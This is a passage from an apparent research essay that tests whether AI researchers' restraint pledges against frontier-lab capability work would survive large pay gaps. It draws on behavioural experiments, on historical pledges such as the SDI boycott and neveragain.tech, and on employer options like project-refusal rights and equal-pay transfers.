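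More money can also make people more honest. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at public and private institutions in 40 countries and recorded whether the recipients contacted the owners. According to Scientific American, the wallets were transparent and held either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. Recipients contacted the owners of 40 percent of the empty wallets and 51 percent of those with money, a result that professional economists had failed to predict.

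The University of Michigan also gave a figure of 72 percent for wallets containing a large sum, about $94. That figure comes from only three countries (the United States, Britain and Poland), where recipients reported 61 percent of the wallets with the smaller amount. The larger sum therefore raised the reporting rate by 11 points, not 21.

Maréchal's explanation is that people are reluctant to see themselves as thieves, and keeping more money feels more like theft. In the keeping condition, P rose more than G. Similarly, a signer might find it worse to break a promise for $10 million than for a modest raise. But keeping a stranger's wallet is plainly wrong, whereas a researcher who joins a lab can find many respected people who think the work is good. The recipients were also at work when someone handed them the wallet, and $94 was too little to change their lives.

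The best evidence on promises at higher stakes comes from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the final, two contestants each chose in secret whether to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem and colleagues found in "Split or Steal?" (2012) that 53 percent chose to split, and that contestants who had explicitly promised to split were considerably more likely to do so. This doesn't prove that the promise held them to it, since people who already planned to split may have promised more readily, and breaking a promise in front of a national audience risked unusually large damage to their reputation. It does show that some people keep a promise when breaking it could gain them thousands of dollars.

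The contestants were also more willing to split sums that looked small compared with the jackpots they had seen earlier in the show, even when the sums were large by ordinary standards. A researcher who has heard of $100 million offers may likewise find it easy to turn down an extra $100,000.

### When someone else may do it anyway

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied the effect of raising the replaced share, r, without changing the payment. The working paper by Falk and Szech (2017) gives the details.

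In one experiment, 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. They first watched a video of the gassing. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if any member took the money. Participants learned afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died. Another experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. If any member of a group took the money, the group's entire €120 donation was lost.

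| Choice | Took the €10 when deciding alone | Took the €10 in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Charity, everyone deciding at once | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| Charity, deciding in turn | 39.7% | 72.1% |

Falk and colleagues assume that people take the money if it outweighs the harm multiplied by the chance that their own choice decides the outcome. That chance is 1 − r, so their model is the keeping condition without P, R and S. The results broadly support the model. When everyone decided at once, being in a group raised the share taking the money by about 13 percentage points in the mouse experiment and 19 in the charity experiment. But most people would probably have chosen the same way in either setting. Nearly half would take the money even when the harm was entirely their doing, and about four in ten refused it even in a group.

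Within the groups, people who thought their choice mattered less were also more likely to take the money. This is weaker evidence, because people often assume that others resemble them. Someone who intends to spare the mice may therefore expect the other seven people to do the same, and so believe that the mice's survival depends on their own choice.

Few people refused when they were certain that refusing was useless. In the mouse groups, about 18 percent of those who saw no chance of affecting the outcome still turned down the €10. In the version of the charity experiment where people decided in turn, 153 learned that someone before them had already destroyed the donation, and eight of them (5 percent) refused the money. With r at 1, (1 − r)H was zero, so the people who refused must have had another reason, such as a rule against taking part in harm. If the signers of a restraint pledge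 came to believe that r is 1, the pledge would have to rely on people like those who refused, or on P, R and S.

Participants also underestimated r. The median person in the mouse groups put the chance that everyone else would spare the mice at about 10 percent, but given how people actually chose, it was about 0.2 percent. When the charity groups learned how the first round had ended and chose again, the share choosing selfishly rose by 12.5 percentage points among those deciding at the same time and by 14.2 among those deciding in turn. Some researchers may similarly keep a pledge because they have never looked closely at how easily a lab could replace them.

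When people decided in turn, only 32 percent took the money if they were first or everyone before them had refused. Once somebody had taken it, 95 percent of those who came later did too. This suggests that visible refusals help and that a single public breach can do severe damage. But the experiment's rules exaggerate that damage, because one selfish choice was enough to cause all the harm. When one signer joins a frontier lab, r hardly changes for the others, so they have almost as much reason to refuse as before.

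### Whether a clear norm defeats the excuse

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) found that people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so instead, but only where no social norm classed the act as immoral. If this holds generally, a restraint pledge could work partly by helping to create such a norm. A signer who came to see capability work as immoral would then give little weight to the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

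A norm may not be enough. Killing a healthy mouse for €10 presumably violates one, yet the replacement excuse still led some of Falk and colleagues' participants to do it. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) measured the norm directly. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines that cost about €1.50. When each person could trade only one unit, so that holding back could reduce the total, 16 percent tried to make trades that brought them a tiny gain. The share rose to 83 percent when any one trader could supply the whole market. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in both markets, so far more people violated the norm in the second market even though acceptance of it was about the same.

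Ziegler and colleagues also put people with roughly average moral preferences together and told them so. These groups behaved just as selfishly, so a few unscrupulous traders were not to blame. Afterwards, people who had traded in the large markets underestimated how much their fellow traders cared about the donations. A researcher who watches colleagues accept lab jobs could make the same mistake and conclude that nobody else has qualms.

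The two results may be compatible. A norm probably has more force when others can see who breaks it, but Ziegler and colleagues' traders were anonymous, so R was zero. Lab employees aren't anonymous to each other, but they have no agreed norm against capability work. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* while continuing to do their jobs. For now, AI seems closer to the case Bartling and Özdemir describe in which there is no norm and the excuse works.

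Recent experiments on carbon emissions suggest that the excuse can also weaken a norm. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked people to choose between money for themselves and lower emissions. Some participants had an excuse, for example that another consumer would take whatever they gave up. They found that excuses changed people's beliefs about how common and how socially acceptable selfish choices were, and reduced the moral cost of making them. So believing that r is high might lower P and R as well as (1 − r)H. If so, the keeping condition, which treats these terms as separate, would understate how much the belief weakens a pledge.

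In his doctoral dissertation, Holzmann (2026) reports an experiment in which someone else could consume what a participant gave up. Total harm rose, apparently because other people did step in rather than because participants expected them to and became more selfish. This fits the labour-market argument for a high r better than the idea of r as an excuse. There is good evidence that r affects behaviour, but the size of the effect varies so much between experiments that none of them can be used to estimate it for AI researchers.

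### Jobs that people think are wrong

*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) comes closest to the decision a pledge-keeper faces, because its participants chose whether to take a job. Before the job market opened, everyone played a game in which they could lie for money at a charity's expense, which the researchers used to separate people with more scruples from those with fewer.

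In one experiment, 240 people in Zurich competed for work as advisers over 15 rounds. The job was harmless in some markets, but in others it required a written lie that would probably deprive a UNICEF fund of one child's malaria treatment. Almost everyone sought the harmless work. In a typical round, 91 percent of the less scrupulous people applied for the harmful work but only 62 percent of the more scrupulous did, even though applicants could ask for up to 50 Swiss francs (about $50). The shortage of willing workers raised the wage for the harmful job by roughly 1.5 to 3 francs a round, when the harmless job paid about 3 francs.

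Refusing could do some good in that experiment, since a job nobody took produced no bad advice. Another experiment, with 354 people, removed that possibility. The harmful job was to pick a false statement about gun deaths among American children for others to read, and to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computers filled any of the four jobs that people refused. People who took the harmful job could pay 0.20 francs to shrink the transfer, but the computers never did. Refusing could therefore increase the harm but never reduce it, much as in Bernard Williams's story of George, the chemist whose replacement would be more zealous. In the keeping condition, r was therefore at least 1.

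The scrupulous people were still less likely to apply for the harmful job (79 percent did in a typical round, compared with 97 percent of the others), and they asked for higher wages when they did. One participant left the session and gave up the earnings, knowing this would not change the donations. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times as much as an equivalent job that moved money in the opposite direction.

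This is the clearest experimental evidence that people have reasons to refuse that do not depend on r. R may partly explain the refusals, because everyone in a market could see the others' photographs and the jobs they had taken. Most scrupulous people still applied, so enough pay could usually overcome their reluctance.

Outside the laboratory, Schneider and colleagues compared Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016 with people's ratings of how immoral each industry was. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4 and 14.8 percent more, after adjusting for differences such as workers' experience and industry size. This is a correlation, and other unpleasant features of those industries could explain some of it.

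Even at face value, the premium on a $150,000 salary is only $11,000 to $22,000 a year, while the pay gap between frontier labs and other employers is about $1.15 million. Moral reluctance can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, so researchers can't take high pay at the labs as a sign that many of their peers are refusing to work there.

The experiments also suggest which people end up in such jobs. In a survey, the less scrupulous participants said they were more willing to work for companies and industries that others considered immoral. If the same happened in AI, the researchers most troubled by capability work would stay away, leaving those least likely to object to anything. But frontier labs also attract people who worry about AI and hope to make it safer from inside.

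One result in the gun experiment gives those people some support. Workers paid to reduce the harm in about 34 percent of the harmful jobs but to increase the benefit in only 17 percent of the good ones. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that workers may have felt able to afford the payment because the harmful job paid better, or may have wanted to make up for taking it. Both explanations would fit a lab employee who gives generously to AI safety. However, two-thirds of the time, workers in the harmful job did nothing to reduce the harm, even though doing so cost only 0.20 francs.

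### Offers that keep coming

It is unclear whether refusing one offer makes the next one easier or harder to refuse. In the markets for UNICEF advice, the scrupulous participants stayed about as reluctant through all 15 rounds, even though they could see the others earning money each time. In the study by Falk and colleagues, participants who decided alone about the charity also behaved almost the same way the second time.

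Other results suggest that moral restraint can erode when people face a choice repeatedly. Falk and Szech (2013) reported that 76 percent of people were willing to let a mouse die when trading in a market, compared with 46 percent when deciding alone. But the traders had several chances to agree, while those deciding alone had one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran further treatments to separate the two influences and found that repeated play, rather than the market, caused the change.

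These experiments differ in many ways and none involved a promise, so they don't settle how repetition affects one. If repeated offers do wear people down, P is smaller in the fourth year of a pledge than in the first, and a signer who easily refuses one recruiter should not be confident about refusing ten.

### Coming to believe what pays

A signer who wants a job may lower H, the harm they see in the work, or raise r without noticing.

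Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how this can happen in "Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining" (1995). Pairs of students played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with $100,000 at stake in the case and a few real dollars in the experiment. Both read the same file, guessed what a judge would award and tried to agree on a settlement. Accurate guesses earned a bonus, which gave students a reason to avoid wishful thinking. Some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards. When students knew their side first, the plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses were much further apart, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they read the file first.

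The students had the same facts in both conditions, but those who already knew their side seem to have read the file in a way that favoured it. A researcher who first thinks seriously about replaceability after receiving a lab's offer is in a similar position to those students. Signers could protect themselves by writing down their estimates of H and r, with reasons, before they apply for any job. If r goes from 0.4 to 0.9 in the week after an offer without new evidence, the signer should suspect that the offer influenced the estimate.

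People can also come to think worse of others when doing so benefits them. In a 2015 experiment by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues, participants who could take more from a partner were more likely to believe that the partner would act corruptly. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (2022), by Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, broadly reproduced the core findings, with smaller effects. A researcher might similarly find it convenient to believe that whoever took the job instead would be reckless, which pushes r above 1.

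People do not always form self-serving beliefs. Falk and colleagues paid uninvolved spectators to predict the choices in the charity experiment, and their guesses were about the same as those of the people who stood to gain. If anything, participants overestimated how much their own choice mattered. But they only had to guess how seven students would choose, and they learned the answer soon afterwards. A researcher estimating r for a frontier lab has to make judgments about hiring, automation and rival companies, and may never find out whether they were right, which leaves much more room for self-serving beliefs.

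### From ten euros to a million dollars

A salary gap of $1.15 million a year is about 100,000 times the €10 at stake in the mouse experiment. None of these experiments shows how P changes over that range. Kajackaite and Gneezy's finding suggests that many people who turn down small sums would accept large ones if nobody could find out, while the wallet results suggest that P may at first rise with the sum. Even the *Golden Balls* jackpots were a small fraction of a year's pay at a frontier lab.

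Other differences suggest that researchers would keep their word more often than the students did. The students made promises to strangers they would never knowingly meet again, whereas a researcher may have made the pledge to friends and colleagues, under their own name, after months of thought. A researcher who broke it could lose relationships as well as their good opinion of themselves, and the laboratory games involve almost none of that risk.

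Time, however, probably makes a researcher's pledge harder to keep than the students' promises. The students had to keep their promises for less than an hour, so they had no chance to meet new arguments, start a family or watch a friend get rich. The harm was also certain and easy to picture, because the instructions told them what would happen to the mouse. Researchers disagree about whether capability work does harm at all, and a signer who joins a lab can adopt their new colleagues' view instead of admitting to a broken promise.

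## Earlier pledges and refusals tested by money

Some earlier pledges lasted for years and put signers' research funding or jobs at risk, which no laboratory experiment has done. But the evidence from them is limited because organisers counted signatures and rarely checked what signers did afterwards.

### The boycott of missile-defence research

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures against it, and they soon merged their petitions. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reproduces the text. The signers argued that nobody could build a shield reliable enough to protect the American population, and that a partial one would speed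 up the arms race. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". This was a true restraint pledge, since a professor could break it by taking an SDI grant.

The organisers collected most of their signatures in the first year. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By January 1988, a little over 7,000 people in the United States and about 5,000 abroad had signed, according to Science for the People, a magazine sympathetic to the boycott. In the 20 top-rated American physics departments, 57 percent of the faculty signed. About a tenth of Anthropic's staff and a smaller share at the other labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which required much less of its signers.

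Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* put SDI's proposed budget at $26 billion over five years. The MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky wrote in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that support for other basic research was meanwhile falling by about 8 percent in a single year. "People go where the bucks are," said James Ionson, who ran the SDI office that funded university research. About 3,000 scientists quickly contacted his office. The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) reported that 42 of 56 physicists at Princeton had signed the pledge, and that Elliott Lieb, a professor there, said refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers.

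Most signers probably gave up much less than the budget's size suggests. Ionson's office supported 17 narrow areas of research, so many theorists and mathematicians had little chance of a grant anyway. Tenured professors would also keep their jobs and most of their pay without one. G was close to zero for these people in the keeping condition.

Engineers had more to lose by signing, and they seem to have signed less often. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, believed that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering community had signed, though he had an interest in thinking so. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that Cornell's head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI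 money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

Staff at government and industrial laboratories would have risked the most by signing the pledge. Many could not choose who funded their work, so promising to refuse SDI money might have meant promising to resign. In 1986 more than 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Forty years later, employees of frontier labs likewise asked the US government to help pace AI while keeping their jobs.

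### What refusing SDI money cost

Some scientists gave up income or an established line of research to avoid military work, though the record doesn't always show whether they had signed the pledge. Science for the People profiled several of them. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Harrison Barrett, a physicist in Arizona, left optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it. The Air Force, not SDI, had funded his research, so he could have continued it without breaking the pledge. Andy Ruina, a Cornell professor who took no Pentagon money, said his refusal might severely harm his career.

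Officials also threatened to cut off critics' other funding. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop collaborating with anyone who had distanced themselves from SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The following year Donald Hicks, who oversaw Pentagon research, said that scientists were free to speak out and he was free not to give them money. The Defense Department replied that he had been speaking hypothetically. A signer who had expected to lose only SDI grants now had reason to fear losing the rest of their military funding, which made G larger.

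No one seems to have published a count of signers who later took SDI money. Checking would have been difficult. Faculty at Tufts University decided to list all research projects in a monthly journal and mark the proposals that involved SDI, but by early 1988 the list had appeared only once. Private research centres took on military programmes and passed unclassified parts of them to universities. According to Science for the People, these contracts often no longer looked military by the time they reached a professor. A signer could therefore have broken the pledge without knowing it, and the absence of known defectors is very weak evidence that signers kept their word.

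### Whether SDI found other researchers

The programme found enough people to continue. An SDI spokesman said in October 1987 that the boycott had "absolutely no impact" because a large and capable group was already doing the work. Ionson had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, but when many refused, he decided that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". Both men had reason to play down the boycott, and no study appears to have measured how much it harmed the research.

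A poll helps explain why SDI could replace the people who refused. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society in early 1986. Those polled opposed deploying the system by 62 to 23 percent but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. Presumably, then, thousands of physicists who disliked the goal would still have been willing to take a grant. Many signers had also never been likely to apply, so their pledges did not reduce the number of applicants. The replaced share, r, was therefore probably high.

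But the organisers wanted to withhold prestige as well as labour. Ionson had told universities that their participation would add prestige to SDI and influence Congress to be more generous. The early Cornell text, which Physics Today quoted in July 1985, therefore presented political acceptance of SDI as dependent on individual scientists. A less distinguished physicist could do a Nobel laureate's share of the research but could not lend the programme the same credibility, so r was lower for prestige than for work.

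John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, told The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's \`star wars'* that he hoped to slow SDI's growth so that Congress had time to reconsider. The boycott may have helped. General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, dismissed the opponents as a few diehards in 1985 but conceded a year later that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact". Congress then tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan requested for 1988, which would still have left SDI with nearly four times its 1983 budget. Several expert reports had also criticised the technology by then, and congressional aides said they could not separate the boycott's effect from other influences.

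Supporters of the boycott pointed to an older and much smaller refusal. In 1957, 18 leading West German scientists declared that they would take no part in making or testing nuclear weapons. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons on its territory, so Science for the People gives the scientists too much credit when it says they killed a government bomb project. Still, a government that wanted a bomb would have struggled to replace those 18 people, whereas SDI could do without thousands of academics who mostly worked on other things.

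The British version of the pledge reached fewer people, but about half of the scientists in 30 science departments at 24 universities (545 of 1,051) had signed it by November 1986, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. Britain had received only £25.7 million in SDI contracts by then, and more than half of that went to government laboratories and a study of European defence. The typical British signer therefore gave up even less than the typical American one.

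### The neveragain.tech pledge

In December 2016 a group of American technology workers pledged not to help the incoming Trump administration target people by religion. Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge* reproduces the opening of their text, in which signers refuse to build any database that sorts people by religion or to help with mass deportations. Later in the text, they also promise to resign if their employers force them to misuse data in these ways. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Leigh Honeywell of the software company Slack drafted the pledge with other organisers. It had about 60 signatures on the day they published it and nearly 3,000 when they closed it.

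The promise not to build a religious registry was never really tested. Donald Trump's incoming chief of staff denied that the administration was planning one, though he would not rule it out, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of Silicon Valley tech workers pledge not to build Donald Trump's* registry story. No employer is known to have asked a signer to build one. Hardly any of the nearly 3,000 signers had an opportunity to break the promise, so it would be a mistake to count them as having kept it.

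The promise about deportations faced a harder test. Immigration authorities bought software and cloud services from American technology companies during both Trump administrations. In 2019 several employees of the software company GitHub resigned over its contract with the immigration enforcement agency. It is unclear whether any of them had signed in 2016, or how many signers at other companies stayed in similar circumstances. Signers could also disagree about what counted as helping. An engineer who maintains an email service the agency uses contributes much less to deportations than one who builds a system for finding people to deport.

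The Outline's *Reasons to be skeptical of Silicon Valley's latest pledge* doubted from the start that a pledge would stop workers from assisting. The organisers had made breaches hard to detect, since only colleagues would know who had worked on a government contract. But an experienced engineer who resigned in 2016 could expect to find another well-paid job quickly, so a signer who had to leave would have lost only some unvested stock and a few weeks' pay.

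### Autonomous weapons and Google's change of policy

About 2,400 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Google's DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals. Google had adopted a rule against AI for weapons a month earlier, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage. While that rule lasted, Google employees could keep the pledge without losing any pay.

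Google dropped the rule in February 2025. Hassabis, by then head of the merged Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post explaining the new approach, in which he argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. This did not break his pledge, which covered only weapons that select and kill people without human control and so left room for a lot of other military work.

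In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because of the change, and that five had recently resigned. It is unclear from the report how many of them had signed in 2018. Most signers at Google seem to have stayed, and most could do so without breaking their pledge, which would have required them to refuse only if Google assigned them to work on a lethal autonomous weapon. The public might never learn of such an assignment.

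Elon Musk, another signer, came closer to breaking the pledge. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that his company SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize for software to control swarms of drones by voice. Whether that work would break the pledge depends on what the drones do and how much control a person has over them. Musk is so rich that money is unlikely to explain his companies' participation. He might have changed his mind about the danger or decided that the pledge's wording did not cover the project.

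### Giving away a tenth of one's income

About 10,000 people have pledged through Giving What We Can, an effective altruism charity, to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. The pledge requires them to give money rather than refrain from something, but they know almost exactly how much it will cost. Someone earning $150,000 owes $15,000 a year and faces the same temptation to stop every year.

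Giving What We Can estimates that 59.4 percent of members record a donation in their first year. Some of the others still keep the pledge, which requires them to give but not to report. In a discussion of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one member wrote that they had kept the pledge for ten years and barely reported any of their donations. A recorded donation also doesn't show that a member gave the full 10 percent.

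Unrecorded donations probably explain only some of the gaps in Giving What We Can members' records. If the 40.6 percent who recorded nothing gave as much on average as everyone else, unrecorded gifts would add about 68 percent to the recorded total. Giving What We Can estimated that they added only about 14 percent for 2023 and 2024. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, but together they suggest that many members who recorded nothing gave little.

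The charity has also found that average giving per member rises with time since the pledge, even after adjusting for inflation. This average doesn't measure how many people kept their pledge, because it can rise while members drop out if those who remain earn and give more. Giving What We Can also has a reason to hope for high retention, since estimates of its impact depend on how long members keep giving. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimates that it caused $6 of donations for every dollar it spent.

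These figures are discouraging for a restraint pledge, though not hopeless. The $1.15 million pay gap between a frontier lab and a typical outside job is about 77 times what a giving-pledge member earning $150,000 donates each year. But donating requires action, so a member can break the pledge just by being busy or forgetful, whereas a researcher can keep a restraint pledge by ignoring a recruiter's email.

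### The biologists who gave up mirror life

The main molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create such bacteria unless new evidence showed that this was safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

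Adamala and her colleagues gave up a line of research they had helped create, but they had little financial reason to continue. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and no company was offering biologists large sums to make them. They could keep studying ordinary synthetic cells, and their warning did not cover mirror-image molecules that might be useful as drugs. Their H, the harm they thought the work could do, was huge, while G was small.

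They were also hard to replace, because only a few laboratories had the skills, and several leading laboratories supported the halt. It is rare for a field to have both few experts and small rewards. The LessWrong contributor who proposed a conditional pledge for AI researchers took the idea partly from this case, but AI researchers would have to give up much more and persuade far more people to join.

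### Researchers who turned down Meta

AI researchers have turned down much larger sums than anyone in these earlier cases. In July 2025 Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, with offers, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody had accepted. Meta disputed the details. Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had also refused Meta, even though Anthropic would not match individual offers.

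These refusals provide very little evidence about restraint, because the researchers would have done capability work at Meta and kept doing it where they were. The harm term in the keeping condition was roughly the same for both jobs, so it cancels out. That leaves loyalty to colleagues, belief in one lab's approach and, often, a financial stake in that lab.

That stake could be worth more than the offer. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $350 billion in the employee share sale in early 2026. A $20 million holding would have grown to about $114 million, before dilution from new shares. An employee who turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 may have been making a good bet as well as showing loyalty. Thinking Machines was worth $12 billion within months of its founding, so its early staff had reason to make a similar bet.

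Andrew Tulloch, the Thinking Machines co-founder who had refused Meta's disputed offer of up to $1.5 billion, joined Meta that October. Two of his co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. None of the three had promised to stay away from these companies, so none broke a pledge. But Tulloch changed his mind within months, so refusing one offer, however large, doesn't prove that someone will refuse the next. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are better examples of restraint, because each left a frontier lab expecting to give up equity.

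### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gain from breaking the pledge or accepting | Could others see it? | Other work available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI boycott | Research grants | Sometimes | Plenty for most, little in a few fields |
| neveragain.tech | Keeping a job | Mostly colleagues only | Plenty, well paid |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing for most signers | Rarely | Plenty, often at the same employer |
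| Giving What We Can | A tenth of income each year | Rarely | Not relevant |
| Mirror life | A distant scientific prize | Yes, from publications | Closely related research |
| Meta's offers | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes | Equally attractive capability work |

No case in the table combines a large personal gain from breaking a pledge with poor alternatives for those who keep it, which is what a pledge-keeper faces after refusing a frontier lab. The SDI boycott comes closest, for a small number of engineers whose fields depended on military money, but nobody tracked what happened to them. The biologists and the researchers who refused Meta had good alternatives. Most signers of the weapons pledge needed no alternative because they had no tempting offers to turn down.

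A pledge against joining any frontier lab would be easier to check than most of these pledges. Employers' names appear on papers and online profiles, so R, the loss of reputation, could be large. A researcher who promised only to avoid certain projects inside a lab would be more like a Google employee who signed the weapons pledge. Colleagues might notice a breach, but secrecy would stop most of them from telling outsiders.

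Even a complete list of breaches would not show what caused them. A Google employee who signed in 2018 and works on military AI today may be doing so for the pay, or may have concluded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that democracies need such weapons. A member of Giving What We Can may stop donating because of a new mortgage or because they have lost faith in the charities. Money can also change people's beliefs, as the experiments on self-serving judgments suggest, and someone whose beliefs changed this way will sincerely say that they changed their mind.

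Many physicists thought the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would never work, and the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow told Physics Today that they saw a foolproof shield as an insult more to their scientific judgment than to their morals. Some may have refused SDI money less as a sacrifice than to avoid spending years on a project they expected to fail. AI capability work is succeeding, and researchers rarely say it will fail, so those who pledge to avoid it cannot rely on the same distaste.

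Richard Ruquist had worked in defence research for 27 years and promoted missile defence as a way to get rid of nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1986, his own calculations persuaded him that the system would be inherently vulnerable, but he stayed in his lucrative job at a defence contractor. He later called staying "somewhat dishonest". He resigned in 1987, after the defense secretary announced plans for early deployment and Ruquist concluded that the project had become dangerous as well as futile. He might have left sooner if the job had paid less.

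## What employers can do to back a pledge

An employer can change the keeping condition more directly than anyone else because it sets pay, assigns work and writes the terms on which people leave. Most of what it can offer lowers G, the gain from breaking a pledge. How much it offers depends on what its rivals do, and the law limits the agreements it can make with them.

### A right to refuse projects

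The smallest concession is a contract clause that lets staff decline certain projects and keep their jobs. A signer who uses it loses no salary or stock, so G shrinks to the value of the standing or interest that the project would have brought. In the first section's example, P and R together were worth $0.5 million. A signer whose G is below that would keep the pledge even if other people did all of the work instead. The employer would have to find somebody else for the project.

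Google DeepMind staff in London have asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They did so in May 2026 as part of a bid to have the company recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. A week earlier, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, the staff also wanted an independent ethics body and the return of Google's old rule against AI for weapons. The CWU reported that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind voted for the bid, though the rest of the staff had not voted.

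So far they have not won the right. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). A CWU officer later complained that management had treated the meetings as box-ticking, while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The ballot had not taken place by 1 December.

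Even if the unions win recognition, Google could keep refusing to bargain over which contracts staff work on. Under British law, a union can force an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but other subjects are included only if both sides agree (government *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind already argues that staff cannot bargain over this. It also reports that departures are a major worry for DeepMind's personnel department, which may be the unions' best argument. The account is sympathetic to the unions and relies on employees who support them.

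A right to refuse projects would have done little for Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer whose resignation drew attention to the dispute. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient, and she objected to her employer's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. A right to refuse projects would also do little for a capability researcher who thinks the whole company is dangerous.

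Some Google engineers have successfully refused work without a written right to do so. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine influential engineers had declined to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that Google postponed it. They were senior, and the company wanted to keep them. A written right matters more to junior staff, who can't count on the same treatment. But junior staff are easier to replace, so their refusals probably slow the work less.

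Capability work is harder to define in a refusal clause than military work, because it has no outside customer to identify it by. Code that speeds up training may serve every team in the lab. A manager can also honor the clause but promote a colleague who agreed to do the work.

### Transfers on equal pay

Someone who works full time on pretraining needs a different job more than the right to decline an occasional project. If the lab moves them to a safety team at the same salary and lets their stock keep vesting, G falls from $1.15 million a year to almost nothing.

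In 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company supported employees who objected to its military work and wanted to move to another project or team, and that its personnel staff would help them look. He didn't promise that a post would exist or that it would pay the same.

A frontier lab could easily afford a firmer promise. If 5 percent of Anthropic's staff, or 265 people, transferred to safety work and the company hired as many replacements, the extra pay would be about $340 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the extra pay would be about half a percent of a year's revenue at that rate. The company would also get the transferred employees' safety work in return. Managers would probably worry more about losing those people's skill at capability work than about the wage bill.

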